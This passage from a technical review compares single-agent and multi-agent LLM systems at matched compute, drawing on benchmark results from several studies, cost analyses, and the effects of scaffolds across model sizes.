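Tran and Kiela tested their prediction with four models from three families: Qwen3 30B, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro. The questions came from FRAMES and from the four-hop part of MuSiQue, where the answer depends on four linked facts. The models had no tools, and the single agent faced five multi-agent systems that had to divide the same thinking budget among their workers:

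- The sequential system has a planner, a row of workers that build on each other's results, and an aggregator.
- The parallel-subtask system gives the workers separate parts of the question.
- The parallel-role system gives the whole question to two solvers, a fact extractor and a sceptic.
- In the debate, two agents answer and criticise each other, and an aggregator decides.
- In the ensemble, the workers answer independently and a judge picks one answer.

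The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over the four models and two benchmarks, for each budget of thinking tokens:

| System | 100 | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 29.0 | 39.0 | 41.8 | 42.1 | 42.7 | 42.6 |
| Sequential | 36.4 | 37.6 | 37.9 | 38.9 | 38.6 | 38.7 |
| Parallel subtasks | 32.2 | 34.2 | 36.9 | 38.3 | 39.6 | 39.9 |
| Parallel roles | 36.3 | 36.5 | 38.1 | 39.8 | 41.7 | 42.3 |
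| Debate | 37.0 | 38.0 | 38.8 | 40.3 | 42.0 | 42.0 |
| Ensemble | 28.0 | 31.0 | 33.3 | 37.2 | 41.1 | 42.0 |

At budgets of 500 tokens and above, the single agent had the highest average, but its lead over the best multi-agent design shrank from three points at 1,000 tokens to 0.3 at 10,000. Parallel roles, debate and the ensemble nearly caught up once each worker had enough tokens to reason. The sequential system stayed about four points behind, which suggests that its handoffs hurt performance in a way that longer reasoning does not fix.

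The token budget was an upper limit, and the single agent often stopped well below it. With 1,000 tokens allowed on MuSiQue, Gemini 2.5 Flash typically used 220 to 290 as a single agent and 480 to 570 in the sequential system. Gemini's counts are approximate, but they suggest that the single agent did as well or better with about half the thinking, and that it sometimes stopped too early.

With Gemini 2.5 Pro on MuSiQue, debate beat the single agent by 47.0% to 41.9% at 5,000 tokens. The single agent reached 45.5% when Tran and Kiela told it to list possible interpretations of the question and choose one before answering, so most of debate's lead in that case probably came from getting the model to think for longer. The same instruction did not consistently help the open-weight models.

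There were two exceptions to the general pattern. With 100 thinking tokens, most multi-agent systems beat the single agent, and on FRAMES with Gemini 2.5 Pro the sequential system scored 65.4% against the single agent's 36.8%. Tran and Kiela discount these results because no system could produce a useful line of reasoning within that budget. The multi-agent systems probably did better because only thinking tokens counted toward the budget. Workers also write out their results, so a system with several workers can do some of its reasoning in that uncounted text.

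The other exception was a damaged context. Tran and Kiela corrupted a share of the input tokens and compared Qwen3 as a single agent with the sequential system, at 1,000 thinking tokens. The single agent did better when they replaced 30% of the tokens with random ones, but the sequential system was clearly better at 70%. Masking tokens gave a similar reversal. When they deleted tokens or added off-topic sentences on a related subject, the single agent kept at least a small lead even at the heaviest level of corruption.

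The reversals confirm that a multi-agent system can outperform a single agent that cannot use its context properly. But agents in practice rarely read text in which most of the words are random. They more often read long tool results full of plausible but irrelevant material, which is closer to the test with added sentences, where the single agent stayed ahead. That test was much milder than a context window full of web pages, so it is still unclear which approach works better on long tasks.

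Small differences in these experiments deserve little weight. Rewording the MuSiQue questions without changing their meaning raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's single-agent score from 33.1% to 35.8%, an increase as large as many of the gaps between systems.

### The evidence across studies

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's audit combined nine published studies with 516 multi-agent configurations. On average, the multi-agent systems scored 3.2 points below a single greedy answer and 4.2 points below sampled or budget-matched baselines.

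The greedy baseline, though weaker, also beat the agents on average, but one study with poor results for its agents supplied half of those comparisons. The averages for the two baselines come from different sets of comparisons, so the one-point gap between them does not measure how much sampling helps. Where a study reported both baselines on the same benchmark, the sampled one scored 3.6 points higher.

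Multi-agent systems did no better than sampled or matched baselines in 74% of comparisons. By the audit's estimate of noise, 35 of the 474 differences clearly favoured the agents and 171 clearly favoured the baseline. In studies that matched a specific resource, the agents trailed by only 1.2 points on average. For a new study whose baseline is right half the time, the audit's prediction for the agents ranges from about 13 points worse to 3 points better.

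Most of the nine studies were sceptical audits, while developers' own evaluations tend to favour the agents. One system scored 8.9 points above the baselines in the paper that introduced it, but 2.4 points below a sampled baseline in a later audit with several of the same authors.

That later audit, *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues, 2026), tested six systems that design their own teams of agents, including ADAS and AFlow, against a vote over five answers. The vote generally scored higher, often at less than a tenth of the cost, but the agents gained clearly on the maths part of Humanity's Last Exam with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Jwalapuram and colleagues suggest that a model must already reason well before it can benefit from a complicated workflow. However, according to Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, the baseline scores are the best of several entries, which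 could inflate them by about as much as the average gap between the vote and the agents.

Jwalapuram and colleagues also built a task that should suit a team. The model gets long tables of share prices and several investors' trades, and has to find which investor could first reach a profit target. The automatically designed teams still did worse than the vote. A pipeline designed by hand did better than the vote, except with GPT-4o. It ran separate agents for each investor in parallel and compared their results with ordinary code. The voting model had to make that comparison in writing, so the code may account for part of the gain.

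Whether several agents do better than one can also depend on the model. In *WybeCoder* (2026), a system that writes programs and proves them correct, splitting the work into subgoals for several agents clearly helped Gemini 3, but GPT-5 and two Claude 4.5 models did better with one agent working in sequence. The single agent was especially efficient when compute was scarce.

### One agent playing every role

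A workflow can be useful because it divides a task into good steps, whether or not different agents carry them out. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) isolates the effect of the steps by having one model carry them all out in a single conversation. When the workflow reaches a new role, the scaffold appends that role's instructions to the conversation, and the model replies with the full conversation as context.

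The single conversation provably produces the same distribution of outcomes as the team if every role uses the same model with the same settings, the tools return the same result for the same input, the choice of the next role depends only on the visible history, and each agent in the team sees the same text as the single agent. Most real workflows show each role only part of the history, so the two versions can differ in practice.

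The experiments ran AFlow's workflows and those of a new search method, OneFlow, both ways with GPT-4o-mini. OneFlow searches for workflows much as AFlow does, but it also penalises cost and has a second model trim each proposal. The table gives the average score over six benchmarks for code, maths and question answering, and the total cost of running them:

| Workflow | Score, separate agents | Score, one conversation | Cost, separate agents | Cost, one conversation |
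|---|---|---|---|---|
| AFlow | 78.9 | 77.7 | $6.28 | $4.09 |
| OneFlow | 79.0 | 79.4 | $2.14 | $1.71 |

One agent therefore did about as well as the team. The clearest loss was on HotpotQA, where the score for AFlow's workflow fell from 72.1 to 68.4 when it ran in a single conversation. The full conversation history may have distracted the model there, though the paper does not test this.

The savings are less certain than the scores. The researchers estimated the cost of the single conversations instead of using the bills. They assumed perfect caching and counted each piece of text only once, but providers charge something for cached text. When they ran Qwen3 8B on their own machines with real caching, one conversation took about as long as separate agents (53.5 seconds against 55.0 with AFlow's workflow, and 4.8 against 4.3 with OneFlow's). Most of the saving in the table comes from OneFlow's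 shorter workflows, which cost a third as much as AFlow's even with separate agents.

The method works only when every role uses the same model, because one model cannot reuse another's cache. In a small trial, a workflow that mixed GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku did not clearly beat the best workflow that used only one of them. The researchers think better mixed teams may still be possible.

### A gain that survives matching

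The strongest evidence for using several agents at equal cost comes from Gao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *SwarmBench*. They measured the average dollar cost of a team, an orchestrator with subagents that can work in parallel, on four kinds of task. Then they let a single agent reason, reflect and revise its work until it had spent the same amount. Claude Haiku 4.5 was both the orchestrator and the single agent.

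On the task of writing a long survey from several papers, the single agent scored 26.2 with its normal compute budget and 31.3 with the matched budget, while the team scored 40.5. Extra compute therefore explains about a third of the team's 14-point gain. The remaining nine points are far larger than the variation between repeated runs, which was about one point. The team also beat the matched agent at answering questions about many documents and at wide web searches. The team did not beat it at finding the causes of software failures, where the team scored 2.0 out of 100.

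The team had another advantage, because its orchestrator could choose among six models for its subagents while the single agent was always Claude Haiku. Gao and colleagues separately had the six models vote without an orchestrator. The vote scored 26.7 on the web searches, compared with 19.1 for the team led by Claude Haiku, but it scored slightly lower than the team on the survey and document tasks. They do not report what the vote cost. Some of the team's gain could therefore come from using different models, and comparing the team with a vote over those models at equal cost would better test the orchestrator's contribution.

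The single agent also spent its extra budget revising its own work, which often helps little without an outside check. It might have done better by reading the material in parts and keeping notes. The document questions averaged more than 200,000 tokens of text, about as much as many models can take in at once. Dividing such a task gives each subagent a context it can read properly, and Tran and Kiela's argument allows that a team can outperform a single agent in this situation.

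## Which tasks gain from dividing the work

The SwarmBench results suggest that the value of a team depends on the task. Kim and colleagues, at Google and MIT, tested this on six benchmarks. They ran nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in five designs, a single agent and four kinds of team. Anthropic retired one model partway through, which left 260 configurations instead of 270. Every design had the same tools, task prompts and maximum number of iterations.

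### Six benchmarks

Workbench, the only new benchmark here, consists of common office tasks with 16 tools. The table gives average scores in percent for the single agent and two of the teams. A few figures are approximate because they were calculated from rounded relative changes.

| Benchmark | One agent | Independent workers | Orchestrator with workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | 34.9 | about 55 | 63.1 |
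| Workbench | 62.9 | about 56 | 62.1 |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 31.8 | about 21 | 31.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 52.2 | 44.4 | 50.6 |
| Terminal-Bench | 34.4 | 35.0 | 27.8 |
| PlanCraft | 56.8 | 17.0 | 28.2 |

Agents that discussed the task as peers did slightly better than a single agent on office tasks (66.4%) and web browsing (34.7%). On PlanCraft, the best team combined an orchestrator with peer messages and reached only 34.6%. Averaged over all teams and benchmarks, using a team lowered performance by 0.3% relative to a single agent.

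The trajectories show why dividing the work affected financial analysis and PlanCraft so differently. To craft a diorite wall in PlanCraft, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves the diorite into the crafting grid and crafts the wall. An orchestrated team assigned the lookup, an inventory check and the crafting to separate agents. The lookup takes one step and every agent can already see the inventory, so only the crafting agent had real work to do. In the financial tasks, a single agent searched the news, then the company filings, and ran out of turns before it had looked at much of either. The team had separate agents for regulatory news, filings and operations, and the orchestrator combined their findings.

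Messages also use up the token budget. Kim and colleagues report an average budget of 4,800 reasoning tokens per task. A single agent spread them over about 7 turns, or 670 tokens per turn, while the mixture took 44 turns, or about 110 tokens per turn. But the paper also reports that the teams used 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens as the single agent, so it is unclear how closely the budgets matched. If the teams used more, their losses are worse than they look, and some of the gain on Finance Agent came from extra compute.

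### Three patterns and how well they hold

Kim and colleagues fitted a regression that predicts a configuration's score from the model's general ability, the number of tools, the number of agents, the single agent's score and five measures of coordination. They used it to identify three patterns.

The first is a ceiling: once a single agent scores above about 45%, adding agents tends to lower the score. In the regression, the effect of more agents is proportional to

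$$0.040 - 0.236\,P,$$

where $P$ is the single agent's score, measured in standard deviations from the average. The effect turns negative at $P = 0.17$, which corresponds to about 45%. That threshold is less certain than it sounds. The margin of error on the 0.040 runs from −0.074 to 0.155, which by itself moves the threshold from 0.3 standard deviations below the average to 0.7 above it.

The paper calls the ceiling its most robust finding, but the statistical evidence for it became only suggestive after a correction for the similarity between configurations on the same benchmark. The effect of the single agent's score by itself remained significant, but that only shows that tasks which are easy for one agent are also easy for a team. The rule fit 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, though each score there is based on 20 tasks and has a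 margin of error of about 20 points either way. A low single-agent score also doesn't guarantee a gain. A single agent scored below 45% on three benchmarks, and teams gained a lot on only one of them.

The second pattern is that overhead hurts more when a task has many tools, because splitting the tokens leaves each agent too few to use the tools well. The mechanism is plausible, but this evidence for it is weak. The regression term multiplies a design's efficiency by the number of tools and has a negative sign. Efficiency is highest for the single agent, so taken literally the term lowers predicted performance most for single agents on tasks with many tools. The raw scores don't fit the pattern either. Teams roughly matched the single agent on Workbench, which has 16 tools, while the orchestrator scored a fifth lower than the single agent on Terminal-Bench, which has two.

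Third, an orchestrator limits the spread of errors. Orchestrated teams beat independent workers on five of the six benchmarks and less often failed to use information already established (8.3% against 24.1%). The paper's best-known figures, that errors grow 17.2 times with independent workers and 4.4 times with an orchestrator, are estimates from the tokens in the trajectories of how much extra work coordination failures caused, not counts of wrong answers. At the level of whole tasks, errors grew only 1.1 to 1.3 times. On SWE-bench Verified, for example, one agent failed 47.8% of tasks and independent workers failed 55.6%, a ratio of 1.16. The independent workers were also a weak baseline, because code joined their outputs without a vote.

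The regression explains 37% of the variation in scores on configurations it was not fitted to ($R^2 = 0.373$). A simpler version, with only the model's ability, the number of tools and the number of agents, explains 36%. The coordination measures could add little, because the researchers gave each design one fixed value per measure and used it for every benchmark. The full regression was better at ranking the designs: it picked the best one for 87% of held-out configurations, compared with 54% using only the model's ability. It could not reliably predict scores on a benchmark it had not been fitted to. For a developer, the scores themselves are probably more useful than the thresholds.

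### Why breadth helps

Suppose a question needs ten searches on each of four unrelated companies. As in the earlier examples, the prompt is 2,000 tokens and each step adds 1,000. One agent makes forty calls and reads 860,000 tokens in total. Four subagents with ten searches each read 65,000 tokens, or 260,000 together, and the orchestrator needs a few thousand more. With prompt caching, the single agent's reading costs as much as about 123,000 fresh tokens, and the subagents' reading costs as much as about 66,000. The single agent's last call has 41,000 tokens in its context, most of them about other companies, while no subagent ever reads more than 11,000 in one call. The subagents also run in parallel, so they finish in the time of ten steps instead of forty.

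All of this depends on the branches being independent and the reports being short. Anthropic advises using a separate context when a subtask produces more than about 1,000 tokens, most of them irrelevant to the main task, and it is clear what to extract. Its example is an agent that reads a customer's full order history and passes on 50 to 100 tokens.

In Anthropic's research product, a lead agent plans a strategy and starts subagents that search in parallel. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, from June 2025, reports that the system outperformed a single agent by 90.2% on an internal evaluation and that token use explained 80% of the variance in performance. This suggests that much of the gain came from using more tokens. According to ByteByteGo, the system uses about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat. A single research agent also uses more than a chat,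 so the multiple relative to one agent must be smaller. Without a comparison to a single agent using the same number of tokens, we can't tell how much of the 90.2% gain came from parallel work and how much from extra compute. Anthropic recommends against multi-agent systems for tasks where agents need the same context or depend heavily on each other, which it says includes most coding.

Running more subagents at once does not reliably save more time. In Gao and colleagues' SwarmBench tests, Kimi K2.5 kept the most subagents running, but Gemini 3 Flash, with a moderate number, saved the most time. Subagents that repeat each other's work or wait for one another add little. Orchestrators also scored lower on merging results than on splitting or assigning the work, and merging is the one step that cannot run in parallel.

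### Attention tax and handoff tax

Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, combine the benefit of a short context and the drawback of passing work on in one formula. The attention tax is the increase in a single agent's mistakes as its context fills up. A chain of fresh agents avoids this but adds a handoff tax each time one agent summarises its work for the next.

Their example is an agent that reconciles a ledger, one transaction per step. If a step fails with probability $\varepsilon$, its loss is $-\ln(1-\varepsilon)$, and the losses of all the steps add up to $-\ln$ of the chance that the whole ledger is right. Suppose each transaction adds $k$ tokens, a summary has $s$ tokens, every token in the context raises a step's loss by $\lambda$, and each handoff costs $h$. At transaction $t$, the single agent carries $k(t-1) - s$ more tokens than a fresh agent would. Summing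 the extra loss over $L$ transactions and subtracting the handoffs gives the advantage of the chain:

$$D(L) = (L-1)\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda k L - \lambda s - h\right).$$

The chain wins when this is positive, which means

$$L > \frac{2(h + \lambda s)}{\lambda k}.$$

With the illustrative values $k = 400$, $s = 300$, $\lambda = 0.000005$ and $h = 0.02$, the right-hand side is 21.5, so a chain does better than one agent only on ledgers of 22 or more transactions. If a longer context does no harm, $\lambda$ is zero and the chain never does better, which is the case Tran and Kiela's theorem describes.

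Handing over after every transaction is wasteful, though. The best number of steps per agent on a long task is about $\sqrt{2h/(\lambda k)}$, which is between four and five here. By these formulas, one agent has a 0.002% chance of getting a ledger of 100 transactions entirely right, a chain with one transaction per agent has a 5% chance, and a chain with five per agent has a 16% chance.

Anchan and Sen then measured the two taxes on computer-generated ledgers with the 20-billion-parameter model GPT-OSS. The measurements implied a crossover at 10 transactions. A chain of agents handling five transactions each beat the single agent at 20, 50 and 100 transactions, with success rates within nine percentage points of the predictions. They tested no ledger shorter than 20 transactions, so the results confirm that the chain does better on long ledgers but not that the crossover is at 10.

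In a pilot with the same model, the failure rate depended heavily on what counted as a mistake. The model solved arithmetic problems after up to 63,000 tokens of unrelated text. Its rate of wrong numbers stayed near 5%, but the share of replies without the answer line that the instructions required rose from zero to 25.5%. Almost all of these replies still had the right number. A scaffold that parses only the answer line would count them as failures, which would make splitting the work look useful when repeating the instruction next to the question might work just as well.

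### A million steps without an error

The most extreme division of work gives every step to a new agent. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, tested this on the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Earlier tests had found that reasoning models usually succeed with up to five or six disks and almost never with more. Twenty disks take 1,048,575 ($2^{20} - 1$) moves, and one wrong move counts as failure.

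The MAKER system gives each model call only what it needs for one move, including the current position of the disks. The call returns the move and the new position, which code passes to the next call. For each move, MAKER keeps sampling until one answer is $k$ votes ahead of every other. It discards replies with warning signs such as a badly formatted answer, because a model that gets the format wrong may have made other mistakes.

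If each sample is right with probability $p$ and all wrong samples agree, which is the worst case, the vote picks the right move with probability

$$\frac{p^k}{p^k + (1-p)^k}.$$

If each sampled move is correct with probability $p = 0.99$, taking one sample per move would almost certainly fail within a few hundred moves. Requiring a lead of three votes gives a 34% chance of completing all 1,048,575 moves, and a lead of four gives 99%, using about four calls per move. MAKER finished the puzzle without an error, and Meyerson and colleagues report that fairly small models without special reasoning training were enough.

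The handoffs must also be nearly perfect. By Anchan and Sen's formula, a handoff tax of just 0.00001 would cut the chance of success to about 0.003%, however good the voting. MAKER avoids this because the position of the disks records everything the next call needs. Few real tasks have that property, and few come with steps defined in advance and answers that software can match exactly. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short program could solve the puzzle directly, and say they chose it to study long chains of steps. MAKER is also hard to tell apart from one agent whose scaffold clears the history after every move, so the result is better evidence for short contexts and frequent checks than for teams.

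### What delegation costs

Dividing work can also save money, because some of it doesn't need an expensive model. In *Delegent*, Gu and Lin (2026) had GPT-6.1 Sol lead each task and pass searching and testing to Qwen3.8, a 27-billion-parameter model that runs on one workstation graphics card. The lead model wrote the code itself and received only short reports from Qwen3.8. The costs below include the small model at commercial prices.

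| Coding benchmark | Solved without Qwen | Solved with Qwen | Cost per task without | Cost per task with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, 50 tasks | 46 | 46 | $0.24 | $0.14 (57%) |
| SWE-bench Pro, 75 tasks | 63 | 63 | $0.62 | $0.27 (43%) |
| DeepSWE, 50 tasks | 29 | 29 | $2.11 | $0.81 (38%) |

The samples are too small to rule out a drop of a few solved tasks, but the savings are large. They grew with the length of the task, and some short tasks became more expensive. Delegation also raised the median time for a DeepSWE task from 25 minutes to 38.

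In the baseline, GPT-6.1 Sol in Claude Code already started copies of itself as subagents on 98% of the DeepSWE tasks, so the experiment mostly compares cheap helpers with expensive ones. The results also depended on a short instruction for the lead model to delegate investigation and testing, make the code changes itself and check any reported fact that its fix relied on. With GPT-6.1 Sol still in every role, adding this instruction cut the cost to 60% of the baseline and raised the number of tasks solved from 29 to 34. When the helper was a 2-billion-parameter model, the team solved 22 tasks without the instruction and 30 with it.

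Kim and colleagues found what looks like the opposite on BrowseComp-Plus, where strong subagents mattered more than a strong orchestrator. Gu and Lin's team scored 192 out of 200 on that benchmark with the small model and 193 without it. The findings probably differ because Gu and Lin's lead model could search and check for itself, so a poor report from a helper did less damage.

Models do not always delegate appropriately. In *MS-Eval*, Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested eight models with and without subagents on 166 office tasks that involve many specialised tools, and marked in advance which tasks warranted subagents. GPT-5.6 Sol started subagents on 93.5% of the tasks that did not warrant them. With subagents, its cost rose by $4.20 per task and its success rate fell. Kimi K3 delegated much less, and was the only model that improved on every measure. Its success rate rose by 10 percentage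 points and its cost fell by $0.40 per task. With an ideal delegation plan supplied by the researchers, DeepSeek V4 Flash was about as successful as it was alone and took about 13% fewer sequential steps, but it cost roughly three times as much.

Dividing independent subtasks among agents does not always save time or money either. In *Designing Collaborative AI-Driven Workflows for Scientific Software Engineering*, Dhruv, Knobbe and colleagues (2026) compared two workflows for translating parts of a large particle physics program from Fortran to C++. In one, many agents translated files in parallel and another merged and tested the results. In the other, a single agent translated the files in a loop and a reviewer checked each round. Both used Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code. The two runs finished the same 15 files in the same 69 minutes, but the parallel workflow cost $43.68, about two and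 a half times the loop's $17.76.

That ratio probably overstates the difference, because the loop had access to notes that Claude Code had saved during an earlier run. A second loop without the notes finished 13 files for $24.50, and the parallel workflow cost about one and a half times as much per file. Each figure comes from one run. Dhruv and colleagues attribute the extra cost to background reading. The files did not depend on each other, but each was short compared with the specification and surrounding code an agent had to read before translating it, and every parallel agent had to read that material again.

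## Stronger models and loops learned in training

A developer who wants a better agent can improve the scaffold or wait for a better model. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) compare the two by expressing a scaffold's benefit as an equivalent increase in training compute. If a model trained with compute $C$ scores as well with a scaffold as a model trained with compute $C'$ does without one, the compute-equivalent gain is $C'/C$. They estimated that LATS, the tree search with a value judge, gives a gain of more than 10 on HumanEval over a prompt with a few solved examples, at about 80 times the running cost.

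These figures are rough because Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments, and many of their estimates are lower bounds taken from published scores. They left open whether the gain grows or shrinks as models improve. A gain on one benchmark also may not carry over to others, while extra training tends to help across tasks.

### Where the gains have shrunk

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Single-agent or Multi-agent Systems?*, reran three earlier multi-agent systems with Gemini 2.0 Flash and set the results beside the original papers' scores:

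| System and benchmark | One agent, older models | Several agents, older models | One agent, Gemini | Several agents, Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT, HumanEval | 67.0% | 87.7% | 90.2% | 93.2% |
| Self-Collaboration, MBPP | 52.2% | 68.2% | 79.6% | 80.8% |
| Debate, GSM8K | 77% | 85% | 93.8% | 94.6% |

The team's gains over the single agent fell from 21 points to 3 on HumanEval, from 16 to 1.2 on MBPP and from 8 to 0.8 on GSM8K. Part of the drop was inevitable, because a system that starts at 94% can gain at most six points. But the share of the single agent's errors that the team removed also fell, from 63% to 31% on HumanEval, from 33% to 6% on MBPP and from 35% to 13% on GSM8K.

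The older scores come from other researchers' experiments, so more than the model changed. Gao, Li and colleagues also compared two generations of Gemini in their own tests. With the newer one, both systems solved more of the same tasks, but the number that only the team solved and the number that only the single agent solved stayed about the same. The team's net gain is the difference between those two numbers, so it can't have shrunk much between the two generations. The team also kept its lead on AIME, the hardest maths benchmark in the study, though it used 220 times as many input tokens and 11 times as many output tokens as the single agent.

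*A Hybrid Agentic AI Framework for Intelligent Supply Chain Analytics* (Lee, Inoue and colleagues, 2026) compared a team, made up of a coordinator and specialists, with a single agent that had all the specialists' instructions in one prompt. Each system answered 100 questions about a simulated supply chain five times, and another model graded the answers from 0 to 1. With GPT-4.1, which does not reason at length before answering, the team scored 0.661 and the single agent 0.655, a gap well within the variation between runs. With the reasoning model o4-mini, the team scored 0.904 and the single agent 0.932, a gap more than twice that variation. The researchers suggest that a reasoning model can coordinate the work itself if it sees every role's instructions. But the single agent read three to five times as many tokens, mostly because the scaffold sent those instructions again with every call.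 Prompt caching would reduce the cost of these repeated tokens.

*Beyond the Model* (2026) compared two coding scaffolds, the elaborate OpenCode and the simpler mini-SWE-agent, on 300 tasks from SWE-bench Pro. OpenCode's lead narrowed as Alibaba's Qwen models improved from Qwen3-Max to Qwen3.7-Max. With DeepSeek's models, the lead was small for the early R1, larger for V3 and V3.1, and almost gone for V4-Pro (34.3% against 33.7%). A model may need some ability to use a complex scaffold at all, but a more capable model can do without one.

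### Parts that developers removed

Anthropic's engineers report that newer models made parts of their scaffolds unnecessary. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work early when it estimated that its context window was nearly full. Summarising the older history did not stop this, so the scaffold cleared the window and started a fresh agent with a written handoff. Claude Opus 4.5 mostly did not stop early, and Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* calls the resets "dead weight" from then on. Opus 4.6 made the sprints in Rajasekaran's application builder unnecessary.

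In Anthropic's account of that system, Rajasekaran first cut the scaffold back drastically, but could not match the original's results or tell which parts had mattered. Removing one part at a time worked better. Rajasekaran kept the planner because without it Opus 4.6 began building immediately and produced an application with fewer features. Rajasekaran concludes that better models change which scaffolds are useful but don't reduce their number, because developers can then attempt harder tasks. The account gives no scores for these changes, so it depends on one engineer's judgement of a few applications.

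### Strong models that still gain

Harder tasks leave more room for a scaffold to help. On GAIA's harder questions, the scaffold made the most difference for Opus 4.7 among the three Claude models when Starace excluded the faulty runs. Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on it. If those runs count as failures, the scaffold made the most difference for Haiku. On the easier questions, the better models had less room to improve. By contrast, the planning tool that Fan and colleagues tested raised accuracy on SWE-bench Verified only for their smallest model.

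A scaffold can also replace a model upgrade. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), stronger models wrote scaffolds for GPT-5.4-mini. Its average accuracy on four benchmarks rose from 48.8% with a direct call to 76.3% across 57 runs, and with the best scaffold it scored higher than GPT-5.4 on all four. GPT-5.4 was tested without a scaffold, so the experiment does not show whether the larger model would have gained as much. The scaffolds helped most where ordinary code could do part of the reasoning.

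### Models too small for their scaffold

A model can also be too weak for the scaffold around it. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Harness Leverage Across Model Size*, ran four small models under five scaffolds on one consumer graphics card. Mingbird is their own scaffold for small models. OpenCode and goose are full products, while pi and mini-SWE-agent are minimal. Each of the 18 tasks required the agent to leave files on disk, which code scored from 0 to 1:

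| Model size (parameters) | Mingbird | pi | OpenCode | goose | mini-SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 billion | 0.664 | 0.172 | 0.112 | 0.186 | 0.012 |
| 1.9 billion | 0.593 | 0.409 | 0.295 | 0.372 | 0.029 |
| 3.7 billion | 0.762 | 0.714 | 0.000 | 0.262 | 0.279 |
| 4.7 billion | 0.968 | 0.893 | 0.632 | 0.718 | 0.150 |

The smallest model completed almost none of the work with mini-SWE-agent, which requires a shell command in every reply and ends the run if the model keeps getting the format wrong. With Mingbird it completed about two thirds, though two repeats gave only 0.50 and 0.43. The 3.7-billion-parameter model comes from a different family, so differences between its row and the others may not be due to size alone.

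Many failures were hard to detect from how the run ended. Of 357 usable runs, 127 left none of the required files, and 85 of those ended normally. In one run under pi, the smallest model sent 274 directory-listing commands, all but one identical, until the context window was full. Mingbird has rules that block a call the model repeats too often. Switching off one of these rules lowered the smallest model's average score by 0.41 and left eight of the 18 tasks without any files. Mingbird is built around checks on finished work, but these made no reliable difference to the score.

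The results don't show whether scaffolds matter less as models grow. Mingbird's lead over its strongest rival fell from 0.46 with the smallest model to 0.07 with the largest, mostly because pi improved quickly. The gap between the best and worst scaffolds stayed between 0.60 and 0.79, partly because mini-SWE-agent did badly at every model size.

Models of the same size can differ in how well they use a scaffold. In *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents* (2026), the 8-billion-parameter Seed-Coder produced no code changes in 1,000 attempts with OpenHands and another 1,000 with Qwen Code, because every run ended in a scaffold error. Qwen3-8B, a model of the same size, hit that error in 6% of its runs with OpenHands and 29% with Qwen Code.

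### Habits as well as strength

Sourati, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Context, Different Agents*, found that the effect of adding agents depended on how a model tends to behave. Seven models worked on 1,514 tasks whose evidence was spread over files, databases, documents and the web. The baseline was a single agent in a ReAct loop. In the orchestrated version, a planner without tools divided the question among specialists, and a verifier accepted each result or sent it back. Both versions had the same tools and the same limits on steps and calls. From the baseline runs, the researchers sorted the models into three groups:

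- Investigators (Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra) almost always examined the data before answering.
- Premature answerers (GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4) often used no tool at all. GPT-5.5 did this on 54% of tasks, although the prompt told it to compute answers from the data.
- Early stoppers (Gemini 2.5 Flash and GLM-4.7-Flash) used tools but gave up in about 15% of runs, reporting that there was no relevant data.

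| Group | Average accuracy of one agent | Change with orchestration | Cost relative to no orchestration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigators | 66.6% | −5.0 points | 1.7 times |
| Premature answerers | 21.2% | +22.8 points | 4.0 times |
| Early stoppers | 19.8% | +1.8 points | 2.3 times |

The investigators' loss fits the 45% threshold that Kim and colleagues proposed. But the other two groups were about equally weak on their own, and only one gained much. GPT-5.5 wasn't examining the data, and orchestration made it do so because the planner asked for evidence and the specialists had to return it. When the researchers forced a single GPT-5.5 agent to use a tool first, or to make as many calls as the team, it closed at most 37% of the gap between them. It typically ran one action and then repeated its original answer.

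Investigators already looked for evidence on their own, so orchestration mainly gave them its drawbacks. The verifier approved 87% of their wrong answers and sometimes rejected good evidence. For example, GPT-6 Astra on its own took four calls to correctly answer whether any metropolitan area had more reports of identity theft than of fraud. With orchestration, the verifier rejected a table labelled "Fraud and Other" as a measure of fraud, and after 41 calls the system reported that it could not tell.

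A written description of the data helped the early stoppers more than orchestration did (4.6 points, at 1.1 times the cost), but it had a similar side effect. Some investigators treated the description as the answer and, on some runs, stopped using tools. On those runs, their accuracy fell from 68% to 31%.

The classification covers only seven models, and both premature answerers come from OpenAI, but OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra is an investigator. A developer who added orchestration to make GPT-5.5 check the data and then upgraded to Astra would probably pay more for worse answers until someone tested the system without the orchestration.

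### Teaching the loop to the model

New models also need less scaffolding because developers have trained parts of the loop into them. The simplest method is to fine-tune a model on records of successful runs, called trajectories, so that it learns to produce the same kinds of steps. In 2022, Yao and colleagues fine-tuned two smaller versions of PaLM on 3,000 ReAct trajectories. Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to call a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on tests of facts, maths and dates. Its fine-tuning used about 0.1% of the original training compute, and Davidson and colleagues estimated that matching the improvement by scaling up training would have taken more than 20 times the original compute.

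Fine-tuning trains a model to imitate recorded examples, while reinforcement learning rewards the model's own successful attempts. When Li and colleagues trained DeepAgent with reinforcement learning, they used one reward for the final result and another for the intermediate tool calls, which made it possible to tell which calls had been useful. Training on thousands of real online services would have been slow and unreliable, so another language model simulated their replies.

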